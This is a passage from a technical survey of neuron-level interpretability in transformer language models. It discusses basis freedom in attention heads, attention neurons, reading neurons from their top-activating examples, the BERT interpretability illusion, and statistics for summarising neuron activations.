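which is a rotation combined with a uniform stretch. $B$ can't mix different pairs, because they turn at different speeds. Tran and colleagues prove that these are the only changes of basis left for queries and keys. In a head with 128 coordinates, the freedom shrinks from 16,384 numbers to 128.

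A single query coordinate is still arbitrary, since $B$ can rotate its pair by 45 degrees. The pair itself is well defined, and it contributes the same amount to the attention score in every equivalent model. RoPE doesn't act on the values, so their coordinates are as arbitrary as before.

The remaining freedom undermines some common measurements. Each pair can be stretched by a different amount, so the angle between two whole keys can differ between equivalent models. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different tokens' keys in two models that compute the same function. They argue that these cosines are not properties of the model's computation, though they don't dispute that KeyDiff works in practice.

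Invariant quantities can be informative. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) derives a score for how strongly a head can couple to RoPE. Computing the score requires no text, and it predicts which heads are induction heads. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The rank correlations were between −0.55 and −0.74 in four models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. However, the score applies to a whole head and does not describe any individual coordinate in it.

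### Value coordinates as attention neurons

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, extend the key-value description of MLP neurons to attention. They define attention neuron $k$ as column $k$ of a head's output matrix, with row $k$ of the value matrix as its key:

$$W_Oc_i=\sum_k\Big(\sum_p\alpha_{ip}\,w_{V,k}\cdot x_p\Big)w_{O,k}$$

The number in brackets is the neuron's total coefficient at token $i$. By this definition, GPT-2 Large has 46,080 attention neurons and Llama-7B has 131,072.

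Yu and Ananiadou score a neuron by adding its output vector to the residual stream, decoding the result directly into token probabilities, and recording how much the log-probability of the correct answer rises. They used 1,350 questions for GPT-2 Large and 3,141 for Llama-7B, with answers such as languages, capitals and colours. When they set the 200 highest-scoring attention neurons and the 100 highest-scoring MLP neurons for each question to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 99.2% in GPT-2 Large and 99.6% in Llama-7B. Removing the same number of random neurons reduced it by 0.14%.

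This experiment removed both kinds of neuron together, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from attention. The number 200 also depends on the basis. For any one question, a rotation could place a head's whole mixed value vector at the last token on a single axis, and removing that one "neuron" would then remove the head's entire output at that token.

Their results for whole heads don't have this problem. Setting the top 1% of heads for one type of knowledge to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 53.3% in GPT-2 Large (seven heads) and 48.2% in Llama-7B (ten heads). For unrelated types of knowledge, the reductions were 9.5% and 8.7%.

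Some individual attention neurons look meaningful. Yu and Ananiadou projected the output vector of neuron 70 in head 12 of Llama-7B's layer 23 onto the vocabulary, and the top tokens included "German", "Greek", "Netherlands" and "Dutch". Training may have placed a feature near this neuron's axis. But the same head ranks among the most important for languages, capitals and countries, so a random mixture of its output vectors might produce a similar list. Comparing the trained coordinates with randomly rotated ones from the same head would help distinguish these explanations.

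They also searched for MLP neurons in earlier layers that activate the attention neurons. Setting 1,000 of these to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by about 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for random neurons. Because the removed neurons are in the MLP layers, the effect of removing them does not depend on the choice of basis inside the attention heads. However, the ranking used to select them may depend on that basis, because it used dot products with the rows of $W_V$.

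*NEAT* repeats the definition of attention neurons but scores and removes only MLP neurons. The method averages GPT-2 Large's final-layer vectors over 2,000 sentences about a concept and feeds the average back in as an input. It then removes each MLP neuron in turn and measures the change in the log-probability of chosen words. On short biographies, the unaltered model favoured masculine words for 98.4% of the men and feminine words for 95.1% of the women. Removing the 11 top-ranked male neurons reduced the figure for men to 5.0%, and removing a single female neuron reduced the figure for women to 13.9%.

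In a separate test on hateful sentences, removing ten neurons reduced the average probability of the correct last word to about 0.000005. A drop this large may mean that the neurons matter for prediction in general, and ruling this out would require a test on neutral text. All of these effects survive a change of basis inside attention heads, but they are not evidence for attention neurons.

### Products of query and key coordinates

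An attention score is a sum of products, one for each coordinate of the query and key. In *Coupling Artificial Neurons in BERT and Biological Neurons in the Human Brain*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) treat each coordinate as a neuron and use its product to measure its activation. BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads of 64 coordinates each, which gives 9,216 neurons.

They compared these units with brain scans of people listening to two spoken stories, with 75 listeners for one story and 59 for the other. The scanner recorded one image every 1.5 seconds. For the words in each interval, they averaged a unit's products over all pairs of tokens and adjusted for the delay in the brain's blood-flow response. They also extracted 128 networks of brain regions that tended to be active together, and matched each unit to the network whose activity fit it best. The best match was statistically significant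 for 99.6% of the units in one story and 98.7% in the other. When they instead matched each brain network to its best-fitting unit, the correlation averaged about 0.44 across networks.

These figures don't show that the 9,216 coordinates are the right units. Take a query $(1,1)$ and a key $(1,-1)$. Their coordinate-wise products are 1 and −1, so both units are active and the score is 0. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives $(1.41,0)$ and $(0,-1.41)$. The score is still 0, but both products are now 0, so both units are inactive. BERT doesn't use RoPE, so its queries and keys can be rotated this way without changing the scores.

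Averaging also discards information. The average product over all pairs of tokens equals the average query coordinate multiplied by the average key coordinate, so it doesn't depend on which token attends to which. Such a unit reflects the general character of a passage. Since nearly all of the units matched some brain network, it would be unsurprising if rotated units did too.

### Projecting heads onto the vocabulary

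In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) read attention vectors with the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to an intermediate vector to rank tokens. Using 100 factual prompts that GPT-2 Medium completes correctly, they measured how many of each head's top 50 tokens also appeared in the top 50 for the layer's attention output, the whole block's output and the model's final output.

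They first projected the mixed value vectors directly, padding them with zeros to the width of the residual stream, and found no relationship with any of the three outputs. When they multiplied the vectors by $W_O$ first, the overlap was clear and mostly grew with depth, though it dropped in the last few layers. The results differ because a direct projection depends on the head's arbitrary coordinates, whereas $W_Oc_i$ is the same in every equivalent model.

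Only the few heads that wrote the longest vectors shared much vocabulary with their layer's output. Within a head, the values with the highest attention weights shared the most tokens with the head's output. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", one head that wrote a long vector in an attention layer projected to "Yamato" and another to "cities". The probability of "Tokyo", decoded from the residual stream, rose from under 1% before that layer to 25% after it.

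These findings about heads and their values hold under a change of basis as long as the projection includes $W_O$. The VISIT tool also displays individual columns of $W_O$ with their coefficients, which do depend on the basis. In either case, a projection shows which tokens a vector would promote if the model decoded it immediately, but not what later layers do with it.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* connects a head to a single MLP neuron. It takes the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights, which measures how much the head pushes the neuron towards firing. In GPT-2 Large, one neuron promotes the token "number". One head activates it in rankings such as "debuted at number one", and another in phrases such as "mobile number".

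GPT-4 wrote descriptions of when heads activate such neurons, then used the descriptions to predict head activity on new prompts. With 20 prompts per neuron, the mean score was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Most of the descriptions were therefore weak predictors, even though the measurement they described doesn't depend on the head's basis.

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

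A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, so it doesn't need to use the head's axes. Yao and colleagues work out how a change of basis affects it. If every input vector $h$ becomes $Ah$, matching changes to the autoencoder's weights keep all feature activations the same. But training also minimises the squared reconstruction error, which in general only rotations and reflections preserve. Suppose the error on some vector is $(0.1,0.1)$, with squared length 0.02. If $A$ multiplies the first coordinate by ten, the error becomes $(1,0.1)$, with squared length 1.01. Errors in the first coordinate would then count for more in training, so the autoencoder might learn different features.

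Rotating the basis inside a head doesn't affect which features an autoencoder learns from the head's mixed value vectors, but stretching it can. Training the autoencoder on the layer's output avoids this problem, because a change of basis inside a head never alters that output. The sparsity penalty determines the features' axes, up to reordering and changes of sign, so features can be studied individually. Each feature is a unit of the autoencoder, though, and the model itself may not use it.

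### Finding context neurons from the weights

Some attention heads spread their attention over hundreds of tokens, and their effect on MLP neurons is simple enough to predict. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studies six such heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. For a fixed current token at position $n$, he approximates a head's attention to position $p$ as

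$$\alpha_{np}\approx\frac{\mathrm{pos}_p\cdot\mathrm{content}(t_p)}{\sum_s\mathrm{pos}_s\cdot\mathrm{content}(t_s)}$$

where $\mathrm{pos}_p$ is the attention that the position would receive if all tokens were alike, and $\mathrm{content}(t_p)$ adjusts it for the token there. The approximation moves about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions.

The denominator depends on the whole text, which would normally make it necessary to run the model. For these heads it is an average over many tokens, none of which matters much, so it varies only moderately between texts. Gibson measures it once, on a single calibration text, and then treats it as a constant. The six heads' combined push on MLP neuron $j$ becomes a weighted sum over the preceding tokens:

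$$\sum_p\mathrm{pos}_p\,s_j(t_p)$$

Here $s_j(t)$ is a fixed number for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. Gibson computes it from the weights and the stored denominators. A large positive $s_j(t)$ means token $t$ in the surrounding text pushes the neuron towards firing. The calculation uses the value and output matrices only as a product, so it gives the same numbers in any basis.

Gibson kept the neurons whose 20th-largest score exceeded 5 in absolute value, and most of them corresponded to recognisable topics. For neuron 704, the highest-scoring tokens include "British", "favour" and "behaviour", and the lowest-scoring include "favor", "color" and "Texas". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It never activated on the calibration text, so a search through that text for its strongest activations would have missed it.

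He then compared the predicted push with the actual push from the six heads on 1,000 web texts, always with "the" as the current token. Across the selected neurons, the median correlation was 0.95, and the predictions left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. The method systematically underestimated the push on a religion neuron in text from the Bible, where very common words such as "the" occur at an unusual rate. Such words also occur at an unusual rate in programs, and Gibson suggests using a program as the calibration text when studying code.

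The prediction covers one part of a neuron's pre-activation. The other heads, the current token and the bias contribute the rest, so a high score for British spelling doesn't guarantee that the neuron fires on British text. So far, the method works only in the first layer. RoPE makes it harder to extend, because which of two tokens a head attends to more can depend on their positions.

### Which quantities can describe a single unit

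| Quantity | Effect of a change of basis inside the head | What it can describe |
|---|---|---|
| Query or key coordinate | Changes; under RoPE, only within its pair | No single coordinate; under RoPE, the pair's share of a score |
| Value or mixed value coordinate | Changes | No single coordinate |
| Attention weight | None | One head at one pair of positions |
| Head's output | None | One head |
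| Layer output coordinate | None | A residual-stream axis, which is itself largely arbitrary |
| Head's output times an MLP neuron's input weights | None | One head's effect on one neuron |

Attention weights are the only individually meaningful numbers computed inside a head. They show which tokens the head attends to, but a large weight on a token can have little effect if that token's value vector is short or if later layers barely respond to the head's output. For a claim about a single neuron, the best-supported attention quantity is the amount a head adds to an MLP neuron's pre-activation, because the nonlinearity fixes the neuron's axis and the amount doesn't depend on the basis used inside the head.

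## Reading a neuron from the text that activates it most

An MLP neuron has a separate activation at every token, so a corpus of 20 million tokens gives 20 million activations per neuron. Most researchers read only the few texts on which the activation was highest and look for something those texts have in common.

### How researchers build the list

*Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* describes a typical procedure. The project ran 4 million random 128-token segments from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, through Llama-3-8B. For each neuron, it compared activations only at the 96th token and kept the 32 segments with the highest values. It published the 64 tokens around that position from each kept segment. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, so this produced more than 14 million snippets. Collecting them took about 12 hours on a single GPU.

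Judging by the text that activated them most, neurons in the early layers respond to single words or parts of words. Neurons in later layers appeared to respond to more abstract ideas. One in layer 15 seemed to respond to the removal of something that relieves a bad situation, and one in layer 24 to descriptions of very intelligent, successful people.

Each step affects what such a list can show, and the choice of corpus probably matters most. If the corpus doesn't contain the text that a neuron detects, the 32 places still go to whatever text in the corpus activates the neuron most.

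Even the real text that activates a unit most may fall far short of the highest value the unit can reach. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) built an artificial input for each of 924 MLP output coordinates in BERT, adjusting it step by step to push the coordinate as high as possible. These inputs produced an average value of 42.5. The most activating single word in BERT's vocabulary produced 1.28 on average, or about 3% of that. Baeumel and colleagues doubt that a reading based on words can be faithful when words reach so little of the range. But their artificial inputs lie far from any real word, in a region outside BERT's training, and they tested the real words without a surrounding sentence. The gap shows that a unit can exceed its highest value in a corpus, but it is much weaker evidence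 that ordinary text misrepresents what a neuron does on ordinary text.

Context length limits which earlier tokens can affect a neuron's activation. At the 96th token, Llama-3-8B can draw on only 95 earlier tokens, so a neuron that responds to something 500 tokens back will look inactive or random. Gerstner and Schütze allow up to 1,024 tokens per text. OpenAI, which released similar data for GPT-2 XL, also published a list of truncation-sensitive neurons, according to documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability*.

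Most procedures also list each text only once. Otherwise a single document that repeats a phrase could fill the list. Gerstner and Schütze examine all tokens but list each text only at its highest value. The Llama project gets the same effect by reading one fixed position, but this ignores over 99% of the tokens it processed.

A viewer highlights tokens according to their activation, which shows whether the neuron fires on one word or across a whole passage. In a model that processes text from left to right, the text after a highlighted token can't have influenced its activation, but it is useful for guessing what the neuron helps to predict. Rai and colleagues quote one group's rule for annotators that a neuron counts as interpretable if a single rule or category explains at least 80% of its strongest firings, for example 13 out of 16.

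### What the list leaves out

Consider two invented neurons and a corpus of 20 million tokens, of which 200,000 belong to legal texts. Both neurons have the same 16 top examples, all from contracts:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which it fires | 10,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Of these, tokens in legal text | 9,500 | 120,000 |
| Share of its firings that are legal text | 95% | 3% |
| Share of legal text on which it fires | 5% | 60% |

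A researcher with only the lists would call both neurons legal-text neurons. Neuron A fires almost exclusively on legal text, but it doesn't fire on most legal text. Neuron B fires on a fifth of all text and reaches its peak on contracts. To tell them apart, the researcher needs to know how often each neuron fires, what its middle and low values look like, and how it responds to legal text outside the lists.

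We have reason to expect neurons like B, because many neurons in the toy networks that computed absolute values responded most strongly to one kind of input and more weakly to a mix of others.

Cases where a neuron unexpectedly fails to fire are harder to notice because nobody collects them. Shi and colleagues describe a learned feature from a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The feature fires on words that begin with S, scoring 0.81 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses. Yet it does not fire on "short", where a feature specific to that word fires instead. Its top examples would all begin with S, so they would not reveal this exception. The feature belongs to the autoencoder rather than the model, but a list of top examples would hide a gap in a neuron's responses in the same way.

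The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct check on MLP neurons, which compresses a neuron's strongly activating examples into a graph of token sequences and uses the graph to predict when the neuron fires. The predictions had high precision and recall in early layers, but both declined gradually in later ones. Top examples therefore seem to be a decent summary of neurons that detect particular words, but a poorer one of the abstract neurons that people most want to read. The method works only for models that use SoLU, an uncommon activation function, so the finding may not apply to other models.

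A list of the text examples that activate a neuron most also leaves out negative values, which matter for gated neurons such as those in Llama-3-8B. Some viewing tools now sort examples by sign. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting model internals, shows the top positive and top negative examples side by side for one model of Python code.

### The interpretability illusion in BERT

A list can also mislead about the texts it does contain. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched for meaningful neurons using one dataset and got a clear answer, but repeating the search on other datasets gave clear answers that differed from the first.

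The study used 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, it took BERT's final-layer vector at the special token that stands for the whole text. It treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron and took the ten sentences with the highest value on a coordinate as that neuron's top examples.

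The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset. In the Quora data, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who saw only one of these lists would have had a plausible theory about the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

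To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave sets of ten sentences to pairs of annotators. Each set contained the top examples for a neuron, the top examples for a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 coordinates), or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they had been drawn at random.

| | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
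|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The sentences that activate a neuron most have more in common than random sentences do. Where annotators found a pattern, it covered about 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 5.1 for random sets. But random directions did as well as neurons, so a convincing pattern is no evidence that a coordinate is special. The patterns also varied between datasets, and each neuron had about 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four.

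The samples are small, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage for neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. A standard calculation gives a range of 61% to 91% for the 80% figure and 66% to 91% for the 82% figure. The last row of the table gives 14% for random sets, but annotators working alone, as most researchers do, saw a pattern in about a third of them.

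### Three proposed causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues first attribute the problem to the datasets. A simple classifier could identify which of the four sources a sentence came from using only its vector, so each source occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. The top sentences in any direction therefore come from a different region for each dataset. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations didn't overlap. It is safer to make a separate list for each corpus than to pool them, because a pooled list would often come entirely from one corpus and look just as consistent as before.

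Different regions explain why the pattern changes, but not why there is a pattern at all. For that, the paper points to local coherence: BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the edge of a region tend to resemble one another whichever direction one looks in. The paper distinguishes three ways in which a concept could be present:

- A *global concept* has a direction that works everywhere. Starting from any sentence, movement along it leads to more and more text about mathematics, say.
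- A *dataset-level concept* has a direction that works only within the region of one dataset.
- A *local concept* is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction at all.

If annotators were mostly seeing local clusters, a neuron's top sentences should be about as close to one another as they are to their nearest neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how much the two sets of distances overlap, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The overlap averaged 0.026 for neurons and directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant overall, but not in two of the four datasets, and both averages are close to zero. The result supports the explanation but doesn't show that local clusters account for most of the patterns.

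A few unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the most outlying 1% of Quora sentences made up 48% of all top-ten entries. Removing that 1%, or even the most outlying 10%, did not eliminate the illusion.

The third cause is the annotators. The most cautious found 0.56 patterns per set and the most generous 1.6.

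A reader can also miss concepts that a direction does represent. If a direction combines ten global concepts, its ten most activating sentences might include one for each concept, and the reader would see no pattern.

### From BERT coordinates to MLP neurons

These "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state, not MLP neurons. The finding that random directions were just as readable is therefore unsurprising, because the residual stream's axes are largely arbitrary. An MLP's hidden layer has a privileged basis, so human readers might do better there with neurons than with random mixtures of them, as classifiers did in the first few layers of Pythia-1B. A fair test would give readers the top-activating examples for both.

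The change of pattern between corpora doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If an MLP neuron responds to several things, its top examples will show whichever one activates it most strongly in that corpus, and annotators are as prone to see patterns in these examples as in any others. The Llama-3-8B lists come from one corpus of educational web pages and have no random controls, so the labels drawn from them should be treated as hypotheses about that corpus.

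Reading activations token by token helps, because a highlighted token considerably narrows the guess about which part of a sentence mattered. Bolukbasi and colleagues had to make that guess from one vector per sentence.

They had looked at layers 2 and 7 only informally, and suggested repeating the experiment on earlier layers and token-level vectors. The September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues still relies on the 2021 figures when discussing top-activating examples, and cites no repetition in a current model. In the closest recent result it reports, a sparse autoencoder whose directions were kept close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several common evaluations. This control is similar to the random directions in BERT, but uses automated scores instead of human readers. The result suggests that the old warning still applies to newer methods,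 but it isn't a replication, and the size of the illusion for MLP neurons in current models is unknown.

### Examples from the whole range

One remedy is to also show text that activates the neuron less strongly. *Transformer Debugger*, a set of tools from OpenAI's Superalignment team, includes a neuron viewer that displays examples from several quantile ranges of a neuron's activations. Gerstner and Schütze describe these ranges as running from the top 0.1% to the bottom 50%. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL data also contains random samples from several quantiles and one completely random sample.

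Readers usually learn little about a neuron from its lowest activation range. If a ReLU neuron fires on 10% of tokens, every activation below the 90th percentile is zero, so a sample from the bottom half is ordinary text on which the neuron is off. Such a sample is useful as a control, because readers find patterns in random text too.

GPT-2 uses GELU, which can make a neuron's lowest activations easy to misread. GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17 when the pre-activation is near −0.75, and returns almost zero when the pre-activation is −3. The lowest activations therefore come from texts that give the neuron a slightly negative pre-activation, not the most negative one. Small errors can also distort activations near zero. OpenAI later found that it had computed its published activations with a slightly different version of GELU. In GPT-2 Small, the median error was 0.009, which hardly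 affects a list of the top-activating texts but is larger than many of the values near zero.

The middle ranges are more informative. If the legal theme continues well below the top activations, that is good evidence for the neuron's label. If unrelated texts appear instead, as they would for neuron B, the label describes only the strongest activations.

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran this check systematically. They divided each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens occurred in each group. A token passed if its frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest, which would happen by chance 1.7% of the time.

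Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron–token pairs passed, and 1.9% passed in all four. If the datasets were unrelated, about 0.5% would pass in all four. Only 0.06% would move in the same direction in all four, compared with the 1.6% that did. So some directions in BERT have a consistent meaning across corpora. The tokens that passed most often would have been hard to guess from ten sentences about songs or battles. They were words like "can", which changed steadily along 120 neurons, and "is", which did so along 99.

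### The same neurons in symbols, text and code

The BERT datasets differ in subject, style and format at once. Naganna and colleagues varied only the format, giving three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They read the activations of MLP neurons in the later layers at the last token before the answer.

In each format, they ranked neurons by how much the answer's probability changed when they swapped in the neuron's activation from a different problem. They kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three formats. The overlap between formats was greatest for lists of 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank for longer lists.

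The test of reading came next. For each format separately, they labelled the shared neurons according to the inputs that activated them most. A label might be "first operand in a certain range" or "result with a certain remainder", and a neuron could have several. For Llama-3-8B, the labels compare as follows:

| Operation | Identical labels in all three formats | Expected by chance | Labels common to all three, as a share of all labels |
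|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% | 0.75 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% | 0.62 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% | 0.65 |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% | 0.54 |

On average, 30.6% of the neurons have identical labels across formats. Naganna and colleagues emphasise the partial overlap and conclude that the neurons keep their roles across formats. The overlap is far above chance, but for about 70% of these neurons, a researcher who worked with only one format would have missed a label or added one that doesn't hold in the others. In the smallest model, the share with identical labels fell to 7.9% for subtraction and 6.0% for division. The paper also gives two different values, 0.83 and 0.70, for the average overlap between pairs of formats on addition problems. The two values agree for multiplication, where every neuron received a label, so the difference may come from how each calculation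 treats neurons without a label.

The design favours agreement across the three formats because it includes only neurons that mattered in all of them, and because the labels about results come from projecting activations onto the vocabulary with output weights that are the same in every format. Labels about operands depend only on the inputs, and they vary more. For addition, 167 neurons had an operand-range label with symbols, 175 with word problems and only 96 with code.

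Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication. In division, copying from word problems to symbols corrected about 90%, while copying from code was less reliable and got worse as more neurons were included. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

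This is strong evidence that the neurons have the same effect on the answer in every format. But copying in the values bypasses whatever normally activates the neurons, so it isn't evidence that the same inputs activate them. A neuron can promote the answer 42 in all three formats while responding to somewhat different properties of the problem in each.

Results from larger groups of neurons can also generalise without showing what each neuron does. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined claims that a small set of MLP neurons can be used to detect when a model is making things up. Detection worked across models and datasets, but the choice of neurons was not unique. They recommend evaluating on several datasets and checking whether resampling the data leads to the same choice of neurons before attributing a behaviour to particular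 neurons.

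## Summarising activations as distributions and ranges

A summary statistic compresses all of a neuron's activations into one number, while a list of top examples uses only a few dozen of them. Researchers can calculate summary statistics without storing the activations. GPT-2 Medium's 98,304 MLP neurons produce nearly ten trillion activations over 100 million tokens, but running totals for each neuron are enough to calculate its average activation and the spread and shape of its distribution.

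### Statistics over unlabelled text

The simplest summary is the firing frequency, the share of tokens on which the activation is positive:

$$f_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[m_{j,t}>0]$$

A neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens is selective, unlike one that fires on 60%. The frequency doesn't show what the neuron selects for or how strongly it fires.

Moments describe the shape of the whole distribution. With $\mu$ as the mean and $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of a neuron's pre-activation $z$,

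$$\text{skewness}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{3}\right],\qquad \text{kurtosis}=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^{4}\right]$$

Skewness is 0 for a normal distribution and positive when the tail of high values is longer than the tail of low values. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and is 3 for a normal distribution. Elhage and colleagues calculated it across the coordinates of one activation vector, whereas here it describes one neuron's activations across many tokens.

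Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured these statistics over 100 million tokens. They wanted to know which neurons reappear when a model is retrained from a different random start. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of four other models whose activations correlated with it most strongly, and averaged the four correlations. They subtracted the correlation they got with random mixtures of neurons, and classed a neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

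Compared with others in the same layer, universal neurons usually had a strongly negative average pre-activation, a low firing frequency, and very high skewness and kurtosis. The remaining neurons usually had a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3. Universal neurons were off most of the time and occasionally strongly on, which Gurnee and colleagues would expect from neurons that respond to a single feature. Most of the universal neurons they inspected had a clear interpretation. For example, for 18 of the 26 letters, they found neurons that fire most strongly on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens that begin with it.

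High kurtosis is evidence that a neuron is selective, but the statistics alone can't establish that it responds to only one feature. Suppose a neuron's value is 1 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Its skewness is 9.8 and its kurtosis is 98, whether that 1% is all French text or ten unrelated things that each make up 0.1% of the corpus.

The finding also may not apply to gated neurons, because Gurnee and colleagues studied models with plain GELU neurons. A gated activation is a product, and products have heavy tails. For example, the product of two independent standard normal variables has a kurtosis of 9, although neither variable is selective.

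### Statistics that compare labelled texts

Researchers can use labelled texts to check whether a neuron distinguishes one concept from another. For example, a neuron's activations might be normally distributed with a mean of 2 on business news and 1 on sports news, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases.

The difference of class means is

$$\Delta_j=\bar m_j^{\,\text{business}}-\bar m_j^{\,\text{sport}}=2-1=1$$

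This supports the claim that the neuron's activation is higher, on average, on business news than on sports news. We can't tell from it how reliably the neuron separates individual texts, because a difference of 1 between the means is large when the standard deviation is 0.5 and negligible when it is 10. Haider and colleagues describe a method by Antverg and Belinkov (2022) that ranks neurons by the sum of the absolute differences between the means of all pairs of classes.

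Subtracting one class's mean activation from the other's removes any constant offset. If one coordinate averages 20 on both classes and another averages −1 on sport and +1 on business, a ranking by average absolute activation puts the first on top, although only the second distinguishes the classes. Haider and colleagues masked Llama coordinates associated with particular pronouns, and found that choosing them by either ranking impaired the model's handling of the chosen pronoun by a similar amount. But masking the coordinates ranked by absolute activation raised perplexity on ordinary text by 8.9, compared with 2.0 for those ranked by mean differences, probably because they included coordinates that the model needs for text in general.

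AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures separation. It is the probability that a random business text has a higher activation than a random sports text, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(m^{\text{business}}>m^{\text{sport}})+\tfrac12P(m^{\text{business}}=m^{\text{sport}})$$

For the neuron above, it is $\Phi(1/(0.5\sqrt2))=0.92$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. A value of 0.5 means that neither class tends to have higher activations than the other. A value of 0.08 indicates the same separation as 0.92, but in the opposite direction.

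Suau and colleagues instead use average precision. To calculate it, one sorts the texts from the highest activation to the lowest. At each business text, one notes what share of the texts up to that point are about business, and then averages these shares. Gurnee and colleagues use the share of variance that a label explains:

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(m\mid\text{sport})+\beta\,\sigma^2(m\mid\text{business})}{\sigma^2(m)}$$

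where $\beta$ is the share of texts that are about business. Both measures depend on how common the concept is, which AUROC does not. Here are the results for the example neuron with two different mixtures of texts:

| | Business is 50% of texts | Business is 1% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 1 | 1 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Average precision | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Variance explained | 50% | 4% |

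The neuron is the same in both columns. Its AUROC shows that it separates the two kinds of text well, but its average precision shows that in a corpus with little business news, most texts with fairly high activations would still be about sport. A researcher who tests a neuron on a balanced dataset and then uses it to search ordinary text should expect far more false positives than the AUROC implies.

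For several classes at once, researchers can measure how evenly a neuron's firing is spread. Tang and colleagues (2024) do this to find neurons specific to particular languages. If $P_k$ is the firing frequency on text in language $k$, the entropy is

$$p_k=\frac{P_k}{\sum_l P_l},\qquad H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

A neuron that fires on 20% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of four other languages has an entropy of 0.68, well below the 1.61 of a neuron that fires equally often in all five. Low entropy suggests that firing is concentrated in a few languages, but it doesn't show that the neuron fires often in any of them, because frequencies of 0.2% and 0.01% also give 0.68. A search for language neurons therefore also needs a minimum firing frequency.

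The freedom to rescale neurons, and to flip the sign of gated ones, affects these statistics differently:

| Statistic, calculated from activations | Activation × 10 | Sign flip in a gated neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | Same | $f$ becomes $1-f$ |
| Mean; difference of class means | × 10 | Changes sign |
| Skewness | Same | Changes sign |
| Kurtosis; variance explained | Same | Same |
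| AUROC | Same | $A$ becomes $1-A$ |
| Average precision; firing entropy | Same | Changes, with no simple rule |

If a gated neuron counts as firing whenever its activation is positive, one that fires on 90% of tokens could equally be described as firing on 10%, because the activation's sign is arbitrary. Counting positive gate values instead avoids this problem, since the gate's sign is not arbitrary.

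### From tokens to texts

Labels often apply to a whole text, so researchers must combine a neuron's activations at the separate tokens or choose one, and this choice can reverse a result. Suppose one text of 100 tokens has an activation of 10 on a single word and 0 elsewhere, and another has an activation of 1 on every token:

| | One strong activation | Weak activation throughout |
|---|---|---|
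| Maximum | 10 | 1 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 1 |
| Last token | 0, unless the word comes last | 1 |
| Share of tokens on which the neuron fires | 1% | 100% |

The maximum activation over a text suits a neuron that detects a word, and the mean suits one that tracks the topic of a passage. Taking the mean makes a word detector look weaker in longer texts, even if the word is just as important there.

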